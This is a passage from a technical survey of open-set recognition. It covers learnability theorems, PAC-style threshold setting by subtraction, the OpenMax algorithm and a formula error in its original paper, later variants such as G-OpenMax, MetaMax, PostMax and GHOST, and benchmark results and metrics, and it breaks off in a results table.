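Another theorem covers the case where the known inputs have one of finitely many possible distributions. If the feature space is also bounded, learning is possible exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each of these distributions, a single rule must come as close as desired to the lowest error on known inputs. The same rule must also come as close as desired to the lowest rate of false acceptance for every distribution of unknown inputs that might accompany the known ones.

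A third result assumes that known and unknown inputs together cover the feature space with at least a minimum density, and that at least one of the rules the learner can choose makes no errors. A region without known inputs must then contain unknown ones. The minimum density also rules out varieties of a known class too rare to appear in a large sample.

Fang, Lu and colleagues had earlier proved a positive result in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021). Their method generates artificial unknown inputs, spreads them evenly over the part of the feature space that known inputs do not seem to occupy, and trains a classifier with an extra label, "unknown". The main assumption is that some available rule separates known from unknown perfectly throughout the feature space. A rule that makes no errors on the evenly spread inputs is then right everywhere outside the known region, so it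 rejects real unknown inputs wherever they fall. Under further smoothness assumptions, the excess risk shrinks at close to 1/√n, about the usual rate in closed-set learning.

Without the main assumption, the bound contains a term for the difference between the artificial and the real unknown inputs, and more training data does not reduce it. The 2021 paper leaves open what happens in that case. In 2022, Fang and colleagues described the paper's assumptions as "very strong and unpractical". The experiment that checks the rate also favours the method, because the unknown inputs in the test were evenly spread, as the method assumes. It used an artificial dataset with two known classes, and accuracy approached 100 percent at 15,000 training examples.

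### Whether the conditions can be checked

Training data cannot show that there is a gap between known and unknown inputs, because it contains no unknown inputs to measure the distance to. Holding out some known classes tests the gap only for those classes. The compatibility condition is no easier to verify, because it covers every distribution of unknown inputs that might occur. Conditions on the known inputs are partly testable. For instance, a sample can show that a known region is not convex, but it cannot rule out a rare variety of known input somewhere else.

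The designer therefore has to justify these conditions from knowledge of the application. Fang and colleagues consider a gap plausible for far unknowns, such as photographs of textures given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Near unknowns may overlap with the known classes, and the impossibility theorems can apply when they do. Fang and colleagues describe a theory of when near unknowns can be detected as an open problem. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happens to have favourable properties.

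### Recovering the unknown inputs by subtraction

A designer who can't justify an assumption about where unknown inputs fall can collect data from actual use instead. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) assume that the designer has a clean set of known inputs and an unlabelled sample from use that mixes known and unknown inputs. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects in which a new catch contains species missing from the training data, and the scientists have a reasonable idea of what share of the catch those species make up.

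An anomaly detector trained on the clean set gives every input a score, which is higher for stranger inputs, and the system rejects inputs above a threshold. For any threshold x, let F_known(x), F_unknown(x) and F_all(x) be the shares of known, unknown and all inputs that score at or below it. If unknown inputs make up a share α of the sample from use, then

F_all(x) = (1 − α) F_known(x) + α F_unknown(x)

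The two datasets provide estimates of F_all and F_known, so if α is known, the only remaining quantity follows by subtraction:

F_unknown(x) = (F_all(x) − (1 − α) F_known(x)) / α

Suppose 10 percent of the inputs in a sample are unknown, and 90 percent of known inputs and 82 percent of all inputs score below the threshold. Known inputs below the threshold make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the sample, so the remaining 1 of the 82 percent must be unknown inputs. That is a tenth of all unknown inputs. The system accepts these and catches the other 90 percent, and the calculation requires no labelled unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes the share of unknown inputs that would be accepted at every observed score, then sets the threshold at the highest score that keeps this share within a chosen limit, such as 5 percent.

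Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the measured share of all inputs below the threshold were 83 percent instead of 82, the formula would give (0.83 − 0.81) / 0.1, or 20 percent, and the system would appear to catch 80 percent of unknown inputs. At 81 percent it would appear to catch all of them, and at 80 percent the formula gives −10 percent, which is impossible. An error of one percentage point is ordinary, because the standard error of a share of 82 percent in a sample of 1,000 is 1.2 points. If unknown inputs were 1 percent of the sample, the same error would change the result by 100 points.

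Liu and colleagues calculate how much data is enough. Let q be the chosen limit on unknown inputs below the threshold, ε an extra allowance for sampling error, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. If each dataset has more than

n = ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of the unknown inputs. With q, ε and δ all at 0.05, the guarantee is to catch 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. This takes about 7,900 inputs per dataset if half of the sample is unknown, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is.

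Samples smaller than the formula requires often worked in the experiments. On artificial data, with a target of catching 98 percent of unknown inputs, the algorithm caught 97.5 percent on average when unknown inputs made up a tenth of the sample and each dataset had 10,000 inputs. It caught 71 percent when unknown inputs made up 1 percent of the sample and each dataset had 100 inputs.

The guarantee covers only false acceptances. It holds even for a useless anomaly detector that scores known and unknown inputs alike, but catching 95 percent of unknown inputs would then mean rejecting 95 percent of known ones. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues measured false rejection rates between 3.6 and 26.9 percent.

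If the exact value of α is unavailable, an upper bound is enough, provided that unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. In the example, a bound of 0.2 would give (0.82 − 0.72) / 0.2, so half of the unknown inputs would seem to fall below the threshold when only a tenth do. The algorithm would then lower the threshold, which catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more known ones. A bound of 1 is always correct, but with q at 0.05 it leads the system to reject about 95 percent of all inputs. Even when Liu and colleagues overstated α by at most one percentage point, false rejections rose by 1 to 33.6 points, depending on the dataset.

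Unlike a gap, the share of unknown inputs can be checked by labelling a random part of the sample collected during use. Liu and colleagues had found no automatic method that guarantees an upper bound on this share. Their theorem also requires future unknown inputs to come from the same distribution as those in the sample, though their share may change. It therefore offers no guarantee for a kind of unknown that first appears later, or against an adversary who chooses inputs to get past the detector.

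### How labels define a new class

All of these theorems take the division between known and unknown inputs as given, and distance from the training examples can't determine it alone. Suppose a beach patrol and a wildlife survey train on the same photographs of hammerheads and great whites. The patrol labels them all "shark" because it wants to know when to close the beach, while the survey labels them by species. When a tiger shark appears, the patrol should accept it as a shark and the survey should reject it as an unknown species. The new photograph is equally far from the training examples in both cases, so no rule based only on this distance can be right for both organizations.

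A known class can also form several separate clusters, as the digits 1 and 5 each do in the handwriting data that Geng and colleagues plot. If the training data lacked one of the clusters of 5s, a 5 from that cluster could lie far from every training example. A letter S, which belongs to no known class, might lie much closer.

The same choice affects the insect survey. If the scientists classified the insects by family instead of species, a new species from a familiar family would count as a known input. The share of unknown inputs in the same catch would fall, and the scientists would need a different α and a new clean dataset before they could set the threshold.

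## OpenMax: the algorithm and its ImageNet experiment

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, replaces the softmax step of a trained closed-set deep network with one that also gives a probability for "unknown", without retraining the network. Like any method trained only on known inputs, it has to assume something about where unknown inputs fall. It assumes that an unknown input may get a high score for one known class, but that its scores for the other classes should not fit the pattern produced by real members of the high-scoring class.

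### Activation vectors and class means

The activation vector of an input is the list of scores, one for each known class, that the network computes just before softmax. A photograph of a hammerhead gets a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for great white sharks, other large fish and whales, and low scores for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult hypothesize that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of scores. Fooling images tend to break this pattern because the process that creates them raises the score of a single class without adjusting the scores of related classes.

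OpenMax represents each class by the average activation vector of the training images that the network classifies correctly. In one ImageNet class, these were 1,224 of 1,300 images, according to the notes Bendale and Boult released with their code. A single average is a simplification because images of the same class can look very different, such as a shark photographed from the side and one with its jaws open. Bendale and Boult expect the relative scores of related classes to vary less than the images do, and they suggest using several averages per class as a later refinement.

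A correctly classified example can still be atypical of its class. In *C2T-OpenMax*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use OpenMax to recognize WiFi devices by their radio signals, and train on both real and artificially altered signals. Some of these examples get the right label with low confidence, and they can shift the class average and stretch the region around it. The researchers therefore keep only examples with a probability above 0.8. They also add a training term that pulls examples of each class closer together. The two changes together raised AUROC by 0.089 in their most open test.

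The next step measures how far an input's activation vector v lies from a class average μ. Bendale and Boult combine the ordinary (Euclidean) distance with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Zhang and colleagues write the combination as

d = ‖v − μ‖ / 200 + (1 − cos(v, μ))

Suppose the class average is (5, 3, 1). The vector (50, 30, 10) is ten times as long but points in the same direction, so its cosine distance is zero. Only the Euclidean part, 0.27, reflects the difference. This is why Bendale and Boult warn that cosine distance alone may not restrict open space. For the vector (1, 3, 5), which has the same scores in reverse order, the Euclidean part is 0.03 and the cosine part is 0.46. In their tests, combining the two distances worked slightly better than using either alone.

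Versions of OpenMax differ in which layer they use to measure distance. Bendale and Boult use what they call the "penultimate layer", which outputs the class scores. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) takes the averages one layer earlier, from the features that the network turns into scores, and uses a scaled cosine distance.

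### Extreme values and the Weibull curve

The activation vectors of some classes are more spread out than those of others, so OpenMax estimates a separate curve for each class. The curve converts an input's distance from the class's average activation vector into a probability that the input is an outlier. Only the training examples farthest from the average carry much information about where the class ends, so OpenMax fits the curve only to the largest distances. The number of distances it uses is called the tail size.

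Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such a curve to have a simple form. The average of many independent values approaches a normal distribution, whatever distribution the values came from (within broad limits). Similarly, if the distribution of the largest value converges after suitable rescaling, it can approach only one of three families. When the values have an upper limit, that family is a form of the Weibull distribution. A designer can then estimate how likely a larger distance is without knowing how distances are distributed in the middle of the class.

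The theorem concerns the largest value in each of many samples, while OpenMax takes the 20 or so largest distances from a single sample, so the theorem does not quite fit. A related theorem covers values above a high cut-off in one sample, but it leads to the generalized Pareto distribution, not the Weibull. Extreme value theory therefore makes the Weibull a reasonable choice of curve, but doesn't prove that its probabilities are accurate.

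The Weibull cumulative probability of a distance d is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

for distances above τ, and zero below it. The parameter τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) interprets F(d) as the probability that the largest distance to be expected within the class is smaller than d. If τ is 8 and both λ and κ are 2, an input at distance 7 has an outlier probability of zero. At distance 9 the probability is 0.22, at 10 it is 0.63 and at 12 it is 0.98.

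Bendale and Boult reject the simpler method of fitting the curve to the class scores themselves, which earlier work on predicting recognition failures had used, because fooling images get high scores too. A curve based on scores alone also would not give a compact abating probability, the property from which their guarantee follows.

### Revising the scores

For each input, OpenMax then goes through these steps:

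1. Rank the known classes by score and take the top α of them (ten in the ImageNet experiment).
2. For each of these classes, measure the distance from the input to the class average and look up the Weibull probability F.
3. Compute a weight, 1 − r × F, where the rank factor r is largest for the top class and declines with rank.
4. Multiply the score of the class by its weight.
5. Add up everything that the weights removed, and make the total the score of a new class, "unknown".
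6. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the new one.
7. Reject the input if "unknown" has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold ε.

The threshold in step 7 tests for uncertain inputs. It can also catch unknown objects that, as Bendale and Boult note, are too small in the picture for the network to distinguish well.

The weight in step 3 differs from the formula in the 2016 paper, which appears to contain an error. The printed weight is

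1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(distance/λ)^κ)

for the class ranked i-th, leaving out the shift. The exponential shrinks toward zero as distance grows, so the weight of a distant class approaches 1 and its score stays the same. The closest class loses the most. That is the reverse of the purpose, and it also contradicts the text of the paper, in which Bendale and Boult describe using the Weibull cumulative probability, which is 1 minus the exponential. The printed version has nevertheless spread. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, repeat it, as does *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Two later systems that use the same software library for the Weibull step multiply the rank factor by the cumulative probability instead. They are *OpenClinicalAI* (2021), for medical diagnosis,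 and the intrusion detector that Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in *VAEMax*.

The printed rank factor, (α − i)/α, gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for three classes, so the third score never changes. The examples here use 1, 2/3 and 1/3 instead. With ten top classes, the printed factor starts at 0.9, which makes little difference.

### Two inputs with the same scores

Suppose a network has three known classes and gives two inputs the same scores, 5, 3 and 1. The first input is an outlier from the first class, and the second lies close to that class's average. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 87 percent for both inputs because it uses only the scores. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assigns the Weibull probabilities directly instead of computing them from distances.

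| | First class | Second class | Third class | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Softmax probability | 87% | 12% | 2% | |
| **Outlier:** Weibull probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Revised score | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 6.27 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| **Member:** Weibull probability | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.95 | |
| Revised score | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 2.22 |
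| OpenMax probability | 90% | 2% | 1% | 6% |

For the outlier, the first class has a weight of 1 − 1 × 0.9, or 0.1, and loses 4.5 of its 5 points. The second has a weight of 1 − 2/3 × 0.8, or 0.47, and loses 1.6, and the third loses 0.17. The 6.27 points lost in total go to "unknown". With the printed rank factors, "unknown" would get 70 percent, and OpenMax would still reject the input.

The printed exponential reverses both decisions. Even with rank factors of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, OpenMax would accept the outlier as the first class with 83 percent probability and give the genuine member an 89 percent probability of being unknown.

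For the genuine member, the probability of the first class rises from 87 percent under softmax to 90 percent, because the other classes' scores were reduced more. But those classes also contributed 2.12 of the 2.22 points for "unknown", because a member of the first class is far from the averages of the other two. With more high-scoring classes, this can cause a false rejection. For example, with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4, Weibull probabilities of 0.02, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and rank factors of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the first class keeps 4.9 points but "unknown" gets 5.5. "Unknown" then has the highest probability, 59 percent, although the input is close to the average of its own class. The rank factor limits this accumulation but doesn't prevent it. Qiu and colleagues found that their version labelled all network traffic unknown until they multiplied the reductions by a further damping factor.

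OpenMax's output also depends on the sign of the scores. Bendale and Boult's proof that OpenMax bounds open-space risk relies on the Weibull probability rising with distance, but the probability of "unknown" also depends on the scores. Suppose every score the network produces were lower by 10. Softmax probabilities would not change, and neither would Euclidean distances, because the class averages would fall by the same amount. The outlier's scores would be −5, −7 and −9. Multiplying a negative number by a weight below 1 raises it, so the revised scores would be −0.5, −3.27 and −7.5, and "unknown" would get −9.73. With the same Weibull probabilities as before, OpenMax would accept the outlier as the first class with a probability of 94 percent. The guarantee therefore needs an extra condition, such as positive scores for the top classes, which training with softmax does not ensure.

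### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in a publicly available version already trained on the 1,000 classes of that year's ImageNet competition. The test had 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes;
- 15,000 photographs from 360 categories that the organizers used in the 2010 competition and dropped by 2012;
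- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class, which other researchers had generated by an evolutionary algorithm or by adjusting pixels to raise a chosen score.

The experiment uses 1,000 training classes and 1,360 test classes, excluding the fooling images, so its openness is only 0.08. The network processes ten crops of every image. OpenMax keeps a separate average and Weibull curve for each combination of class and crop, and averages the ten resulting probabilities before applying the threshold.

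The comparison included the base network, which never rejects anything, and the same network with the best threshold on its softmax probability. OpenMax classified 9,847 more images correctly than the base network and 3,450 more than thresholded softmax, or 12.3 and 4.3 percent of the 80,000 images. These counts must include correct rejections, since the base network gets every unknown image wrong.

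These gains start from a low baseline. AlexNet correctly labels about 57 percent of the validation images, or roughly 28,500, which is 36 percent of all the test images. Adding the reported gains gives about 44 percent for thresholded softmax and 48 percent for OpenMax, so OpenMax still got about half of the images wrong. Many of these errors are confusions between known classes, which OpenMax was not designed to correct.

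Bendale and Boult also report an F-measure of 0.595 for OpenMax and 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine, an older method, trained on the same activation vectors. Better features therefore do not explain OpenMax's advantage. The comparison with thresholded softmax also controls for features, because both methods use the same trained network.

Individual images show where OpenMax makes a difference. Bendale and Boult list the following probabilities for the class named in each row.

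| Image | Class | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real baseball | Baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | Baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks | Baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Real hammerhead | Hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Unknown fish | Hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |

OpenMax reduces the probability for both fooling images to zero. It changes the probabilities much less for the photographs of unknown objects, which a softmax threshold could already reject, and it slightly raises the probability that the rocks are a baseball.

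### Tuning and the composition of the test

OpenMax has three settings: the tail size, the number of top classes to revise and the threshold ε. A larger tail size includes smaller distances from the class average, so the Weibull curve starts to rise sooner and the system rejects more images of every kind. Bendale and Boult found that rejection of unknown and fooling images kept improving as the tail grew, but beyond 20 the system rejected too many known images and F-measure fell. Revising the top ten classes worked best. Revising fewer lowered F-measure, and revising more barely improved it, probably because the scores of lower-ranked classes are too small to matter.

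Bendale and Boult recommend choosing these settings by a search over training images and a sample of open-set images. They used data separate from the test images, and no fooling images, to set the threshold. They describe the search as basic calibration and add that nobody can optimize a threshold by experiment over all unknown unknowns. Still, this tuning uses some unknown inputs, even though the network and the Weibull curves use only known classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well OpenMax would do without such a sample, or with one very different from the unknown inputs it later received.

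The overall gain of 3,450 images also depends on the mix of images in the test. Unknown images make up 37.5 percent of the test, and half of them are artificial fooling images. OpenMax gains when it correctly rejects an unknown image and loses when it rejects a known image that the network had labelled correctly. If only one input in a hundred were unknown, the losses would matter far more. Bendale and Boult describe the effect on known classes as modest, but the total doesn't separate that effect from the gains on unknown images, or real unknown objects from fooling images.

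Bisgin and colleagues object that using all 1,000 classes as known prevents large differences between known and unknown classes and leaves no separate negative classes, which some rival methods need for training. This design also makes repeated experiments require a lot of computation. Their own tests divide ImageNet into known, negative and unknown classes at several levels of similarity.

### Which unknown inputs OpenMax accepts

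OpenMax compares an input with the averages of its highest-scoring classes, so it is poorly suited to detecting an unknown class that produces nearly the same pattern as a known one. Bendale and Boult state that it is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. In one of their examples, both softmax and OpenMax accept a subway train, a category that was not in the 2012 set, as a streetcar. OpenMax gives this wrong label a higher probability (0.64) than softmax does (0.52). Bendale and Boult say this kind of similarity is why OpenMax rejects fooling images much better than real unknown objects.

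The same limit applies to adversarial images, in which small changes to the pixels make a network mislabel a photograph. Bendale and Boult show a hammerhead altered so that the network labels it "scuba diver". OpenMax assigns "unknown" a probability of 0.49 and rejects the image. After the image is slightly blurred, OpenMax labels it a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. If the alteration had instead made the network label the hammerhead a great white, they expect OpenMax would have missed it. They left adversarial images out of the experiment because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they picked.

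OpenMax also makes mistakes on known classes that softmax avoids. Softmax correctly labels a photograph of a gyromitra, a type of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejects it as unknown. OpenMax also relabels a police van as an ambulance. Some rejections are more useful. In a picture of an agama lizard and a jeep, the network's top class is "jeep" although the official label is "agama". OpenMax rejects the whole picture but correctly labels separate crops of the lizard and the jeep.

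### Generative OpenMax and MetaMax

Generative OpenMax, or G-OpenMax, is one of two later methods that change what OpenMax learns from. It trains the classifier on artificial examples of unknown classes. Ge and colleagues produce these with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The first network takes a code for the class it should generate. Once it can generate the known classes, Ge and colleagues give it mixtures of their codes to produce images that fall between those classes. They keep only the images that the original classifier does not assign to the class with the most weight in the mixture, and train a new classifier with these as an extra class. The Weibull step then works as before, except that "unknown" now has its own score and average.

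This assumes that unknown classes share features with the known ones, as new letters share strokes with familiar letters. The generator, trained on the digits 2 to 7, produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. On handwritten digits and a larger set of symbols, Ge and colleagues report a better F-measure than OpenMax, and nearly 10 percentage points more accuracy on unknown inputs at the best threshold. Ordinary softmax with the same extra class roughly matched OpenMax on digits, so part of the benefit comes from the artificial examples alone. On ImageNet they found no obvious improvement. The generated images had unrealistic colours and shapes or looked like one of the known classes.

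*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops OpenMax's class averages and distances. The paper argues that the few largest distances may represent a class badly when data is limited, and that each training image supplies only one distance. MetaMax fits the Weibull curve for a class to the scores that its images get for all the other classes, so with ten known classes each image supplies nine values. For a new input, it leaves the top score unchanged, reduces the scores of the runners-up and adds the difference to "unknown".

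Lyu and colleagues tested MetaMax on four collections of small images, mostly with six known and four unknown classes. With the same type of network, MetaMax had a higher F-measure than OpenMax on all four, for example 0.711 against 0.669 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Varying the number of values in the tail from 2 to 30 barely changed the result. But MetaMax does not use the distance from known data, which Bendale and Boult's guarantee depends on. It models scores instead, an approach they had rejected because of fooling images. The four collections contain no fooling images, so the tests did not measure how well MetaMax handles them.

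## Benchmark comparisons since OpenMax

The unknown photographs in the OpenMax experiment came from categories that ImageNet's organizers had labelled and later dropped. Most later tests also draw their unknown inputs from labelled categories. Researchers train a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and withhold the others until the test.

### Withheld classes

*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) trains on six of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer and dogs) and uses the other four (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as the unknown classes. All the images come from one collection, so a method can't pass the test by detecting a different camera or image size. The images are also all labeled, so researchers can count false acceptances and false rejections exactly and run competing methods on the same images. Researchers often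 average over several random splits because the result depends on which classes are known. For example, trucks are harder to reject when cars are among the known classes.

Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, withhold people instead of kinds of object. Their dataset contains hand measurements from 21 people. They treat each person in turn as the unknown and the other 20 as the known classes. To set the threshold, they temporarily withhold a second person, so the real unknown plays no part in tuning. An ensemble of decision trees identified known people with 99.5 percent accuracy. It falsely accepted 14.9 percent of samples from the withheld person and falsely rejected 8.3 percent of samples from known people. A neural network with OpenMax had an accuracy of 95.1 percent, a false acceptance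 rate of 26.6 percent and a false rejection rate of 25.4 percent.

The figures for known people may be too favourable because the test seems to include training samples. Moharrer and colleagues write that they train on the known people's samples and then evaluate on the complete dataset. Tree ensembles fit their training samples very closely, so this overlap would help them more than the neural network.

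### Accuracy on known classes and the maximum raw score

In the hand test, the classifier with the highest accuracy on known people was also the best at rejecting strangers. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, had also found that image classifiers' accuracy on known classes correlated strongly with their open-set performance. They concluded that a well-trained closed-set classifier can match or beat specialized methods if it rejects inputs whose highest raw score is low. This rule uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards.

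Because closed-set accuracy and rejection of unknowns are correlated, a new method that improves both may reject better because its classifier is more accurate. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline with equal closed-set accuracy.

Vaze and colleagues also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. In its largest test, the 1,000 ImageNet classes are known and the unknown classes come from a bigger collection, ImageNet-21K-P, with no overlap. Other tests use species of birds and models of cars and aircraft. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, report these AUROC values for a standard network with the maximum raw score:

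| Known classes | Far unknowns | Near unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Birds | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cars | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Later results weaken both of Vaze and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues found that using the maximum raw score instead of softmax raised average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.903 on four small open-set tests. On the ImageNet test, it raised AUROC by only about 0.001 for far unknowns and even less for near ones. They also found that accuracy and detection were positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones. The positive correlation is therefore not a general rule, but the comparison covers only a few training methods, so it doesn't show that making a given network more accurate would make it worse at rejection.

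### New categories and changed conditions

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to run methods from open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection on each other's tests. They distinguish semantic shift, in which a new category appears, from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but the conditions change. For a vehicle's vision system that has learned to recognize cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift.

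Standard tests of out-of-distribution detection use images that differ from the training images in both category and appearance. A network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, might be tested on pictures of house numbers, textures and scenes. Softmax had an average AUROC of 0.934 on six tests of this kind and 0.889 on the four open-set tests. Methods that did well in one group of tests tended to do well in the other.

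The maximum raw score was more useful for detecting covariate shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar ImageNet classes, it raised AUROC from 0.805 to 0.867. Rejecting unfamiliar styles may be useful, but rejecting a drawing of a dog is an error if the designer wants it to count as a dog.

Outlier Exposure performed best on the small tests. It adds real outlier images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. With softmax scores, average AUROC rose to 0.986 on the out-of-distribution tests and 0.932 on the open-set tests. The advantage largely disappeared at larger scale. With photographs of places as outliers, AUROC on ImageNet rose slightly, to 0.82 for far unknowns and 0.76 for near ones. On birds it fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for far unknowns and from 0.79 to 0.74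 for near ones. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the unknown test inputs.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why a low raw score would indicate an unknown class. As Wang and colleagues describe it, an unknown input fails to activate the network pathways that known inputs activate. On this account, the network detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network that has learned only dogs, frogs and birds has no feature for a raccoon's mask. It can reject the raccoon only because the raccoon activates the "dog" features weakly.

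If the hypothesis is correct, a network trained to recognize horses might accept a unicorn as a horse, because every feature of a horse is present and nothing in the network responds to the horn. It might also reject a real horse standing half behind a wall, because many familiar features are missing.

Wang and colleagues' measurements partly fit the hypothesis. Unknown inputs had shorter feature vectors than known inputs, as one would expect if fewer features were active. When the unknown images came from withheld CIFAR-10 classes, their activity was similar to that of known images in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, which the withheld classes share with the known ones.

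However, studies disagree on whether unknown inputs have shorter feature vectors than known ones. Cruz and colleagues, who published the PostMax method in 2024, found that unknown inputs had longer vectors on large datasets. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) again found shorter vectors for unknown inputs in networks with standard training. A rule that always treats inputs with short vectors as unknown would therefore fail on some networks.

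### PostMax and GHOST

PostMax divides the highest raw score by the length of the feature vector. Van den Bergh and colleagues add 1 to the length so that very short vectors don't cause problems. Leaving out any constant term, a raw score is the length of the feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so the division leaves a number that depends almost entirely on direction. PostMax then converts this number into a probability with a generalized Pareto distribution, fitted to the correctly classified training examples of all classes together.

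*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, uses distance from the class average instead. It records the average and standard deviation of every feature for each known class. For a new input, it takes the class with the highest raw score, adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from that class's average, and divides the raw score by the total. GHOST has no settings to tune, whereas OpenMax has several.

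Suppose a class has average features (4, 2) with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and its raw score is the sum of the two features. The table compares a typical member with two inputs far from the data.

| Features | Raw score | PostMax, before the curve | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member at (5, 2.5) | 7.5 | 1.14 | 3.75 |
| Far input at (40, 0) | 40 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Far input at (50, 25) | 75 | 1.32 | 0.82 |

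For the member, each feature is one standard deviation from the average, so GHOST divides 7.5 by 2. The input at (50, 25) is 46 standard deviations away on each feature, so GHOST divides 75 by 92. The maximum raw score ranks both far inputs above the member. PostMax ranks (40, 0) below the member but (50, 25) above it, because (50, 25) lies in the same direction as the member. GHOST ranks both far inputs below the member.

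None of the three scores falls to zero with distance, which was the condition for bounding open-space risk. The raw score grows without limit in some directions. In the example, a PostMax threshold that accepts the member also accepts everything farther out in the same direction. GHOST's score levels off at no more than 1, because the raw score and the number of standard deviations both grow in proportion to distance, so only a threshold above 1 encloses a bounded region. Like OpenMax, GHOST also has trouble with negative scores, because dividing a negative number by a larger total brings it closer to zero and makes the input look more familiar.

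### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over every threshold, including thresholds that accept half of the unknown inputs, and it does not measure whether known inputs get the right label. In the earlier example, with known inputs scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and unknown inputs scored 0.5 and 0.2, AUROC stays at 0.83 even if the classifier mislabels the known input scored 0.8.

OpenAUC, which Zitai Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, corrects this. It is the probability that a classifier labels a random known input correctly and scores it higher than a random unknown input. In the example, the known input at 0.9 meets both conditions when paired with either unknown input, the one at 0.4 meets them only when paired with the unknown input at 0.2, and the mislabelled one never does. Three of the six pairs count, so OpenAUC is 0.5. A closely related measure, AUOSCR, is the area under a curve that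 plots the share of known inputs accepted with the right label against the share of unknown inputs accepted. Apart from ties, it equals OpenAUC. Neither measure can exceed the accuracy on known classes, because both count only known inputs that are labelled correctly.

A system in use has a single threshold, so the most direct measure is the correct classification rate at a fixed false-acceptance rate. The researcher chooses a tolerable false-acceptance rate, such as 1 percent, sets the threshold that produces it, and counts the known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. In the example, a threshold just above 0.5 allows no false acceptances and accepts the inputs at 0.9 and 0.8. Only one of these has the right label, so the rate is one in three known inputs. This measure uses the unknown test inputs to set the threshold, which a designer could not do in practice, so Van den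 Bergh and colleagues also report results with a threshold fixed on separate validation data.

The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In one test, a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes received images from those classes and from 50 unknown ones. GHOST had an AUROC of 0.918 and softmax 0.916. But at a threshold that accepted 1 percent of unknown inputs, GHOST correctly classified only 11.6 percent of known inputs and softmax 54.2 percent. Some unknown inputs must have had very high GHOST scores, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded most known inputs.

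### Five methods on the same ImageNet data

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared softmax, OpenMax, the maximum raw score, PostMax and GHOST on three divisions of ImageNet. The unknown classes are far from the known ones in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, in P1 and near them in P2 and P3. They trained the networks from scratch because a pretrained network might already have seen the unknown classes. The table gives AUROC, followed by the percentage of known inputs correctly classified at 1 percent false acceptance.

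| Method | P1 (far) | P2 (near) | P3 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.953; 53.4 | 0.801; 21.8 | 0.864; 21.4 |
| OpenMax | 0.987; 65.0 | 0.834; 24.5 | 0.864; 20.9 |
| Maximum raw score | 0.985; 64.1 | 0.878; 25.0 | 0.877; 14.6 |
| PostMax | 0.980; 65.9 | 0.882; 30.5 | 0.887; 17.7 |
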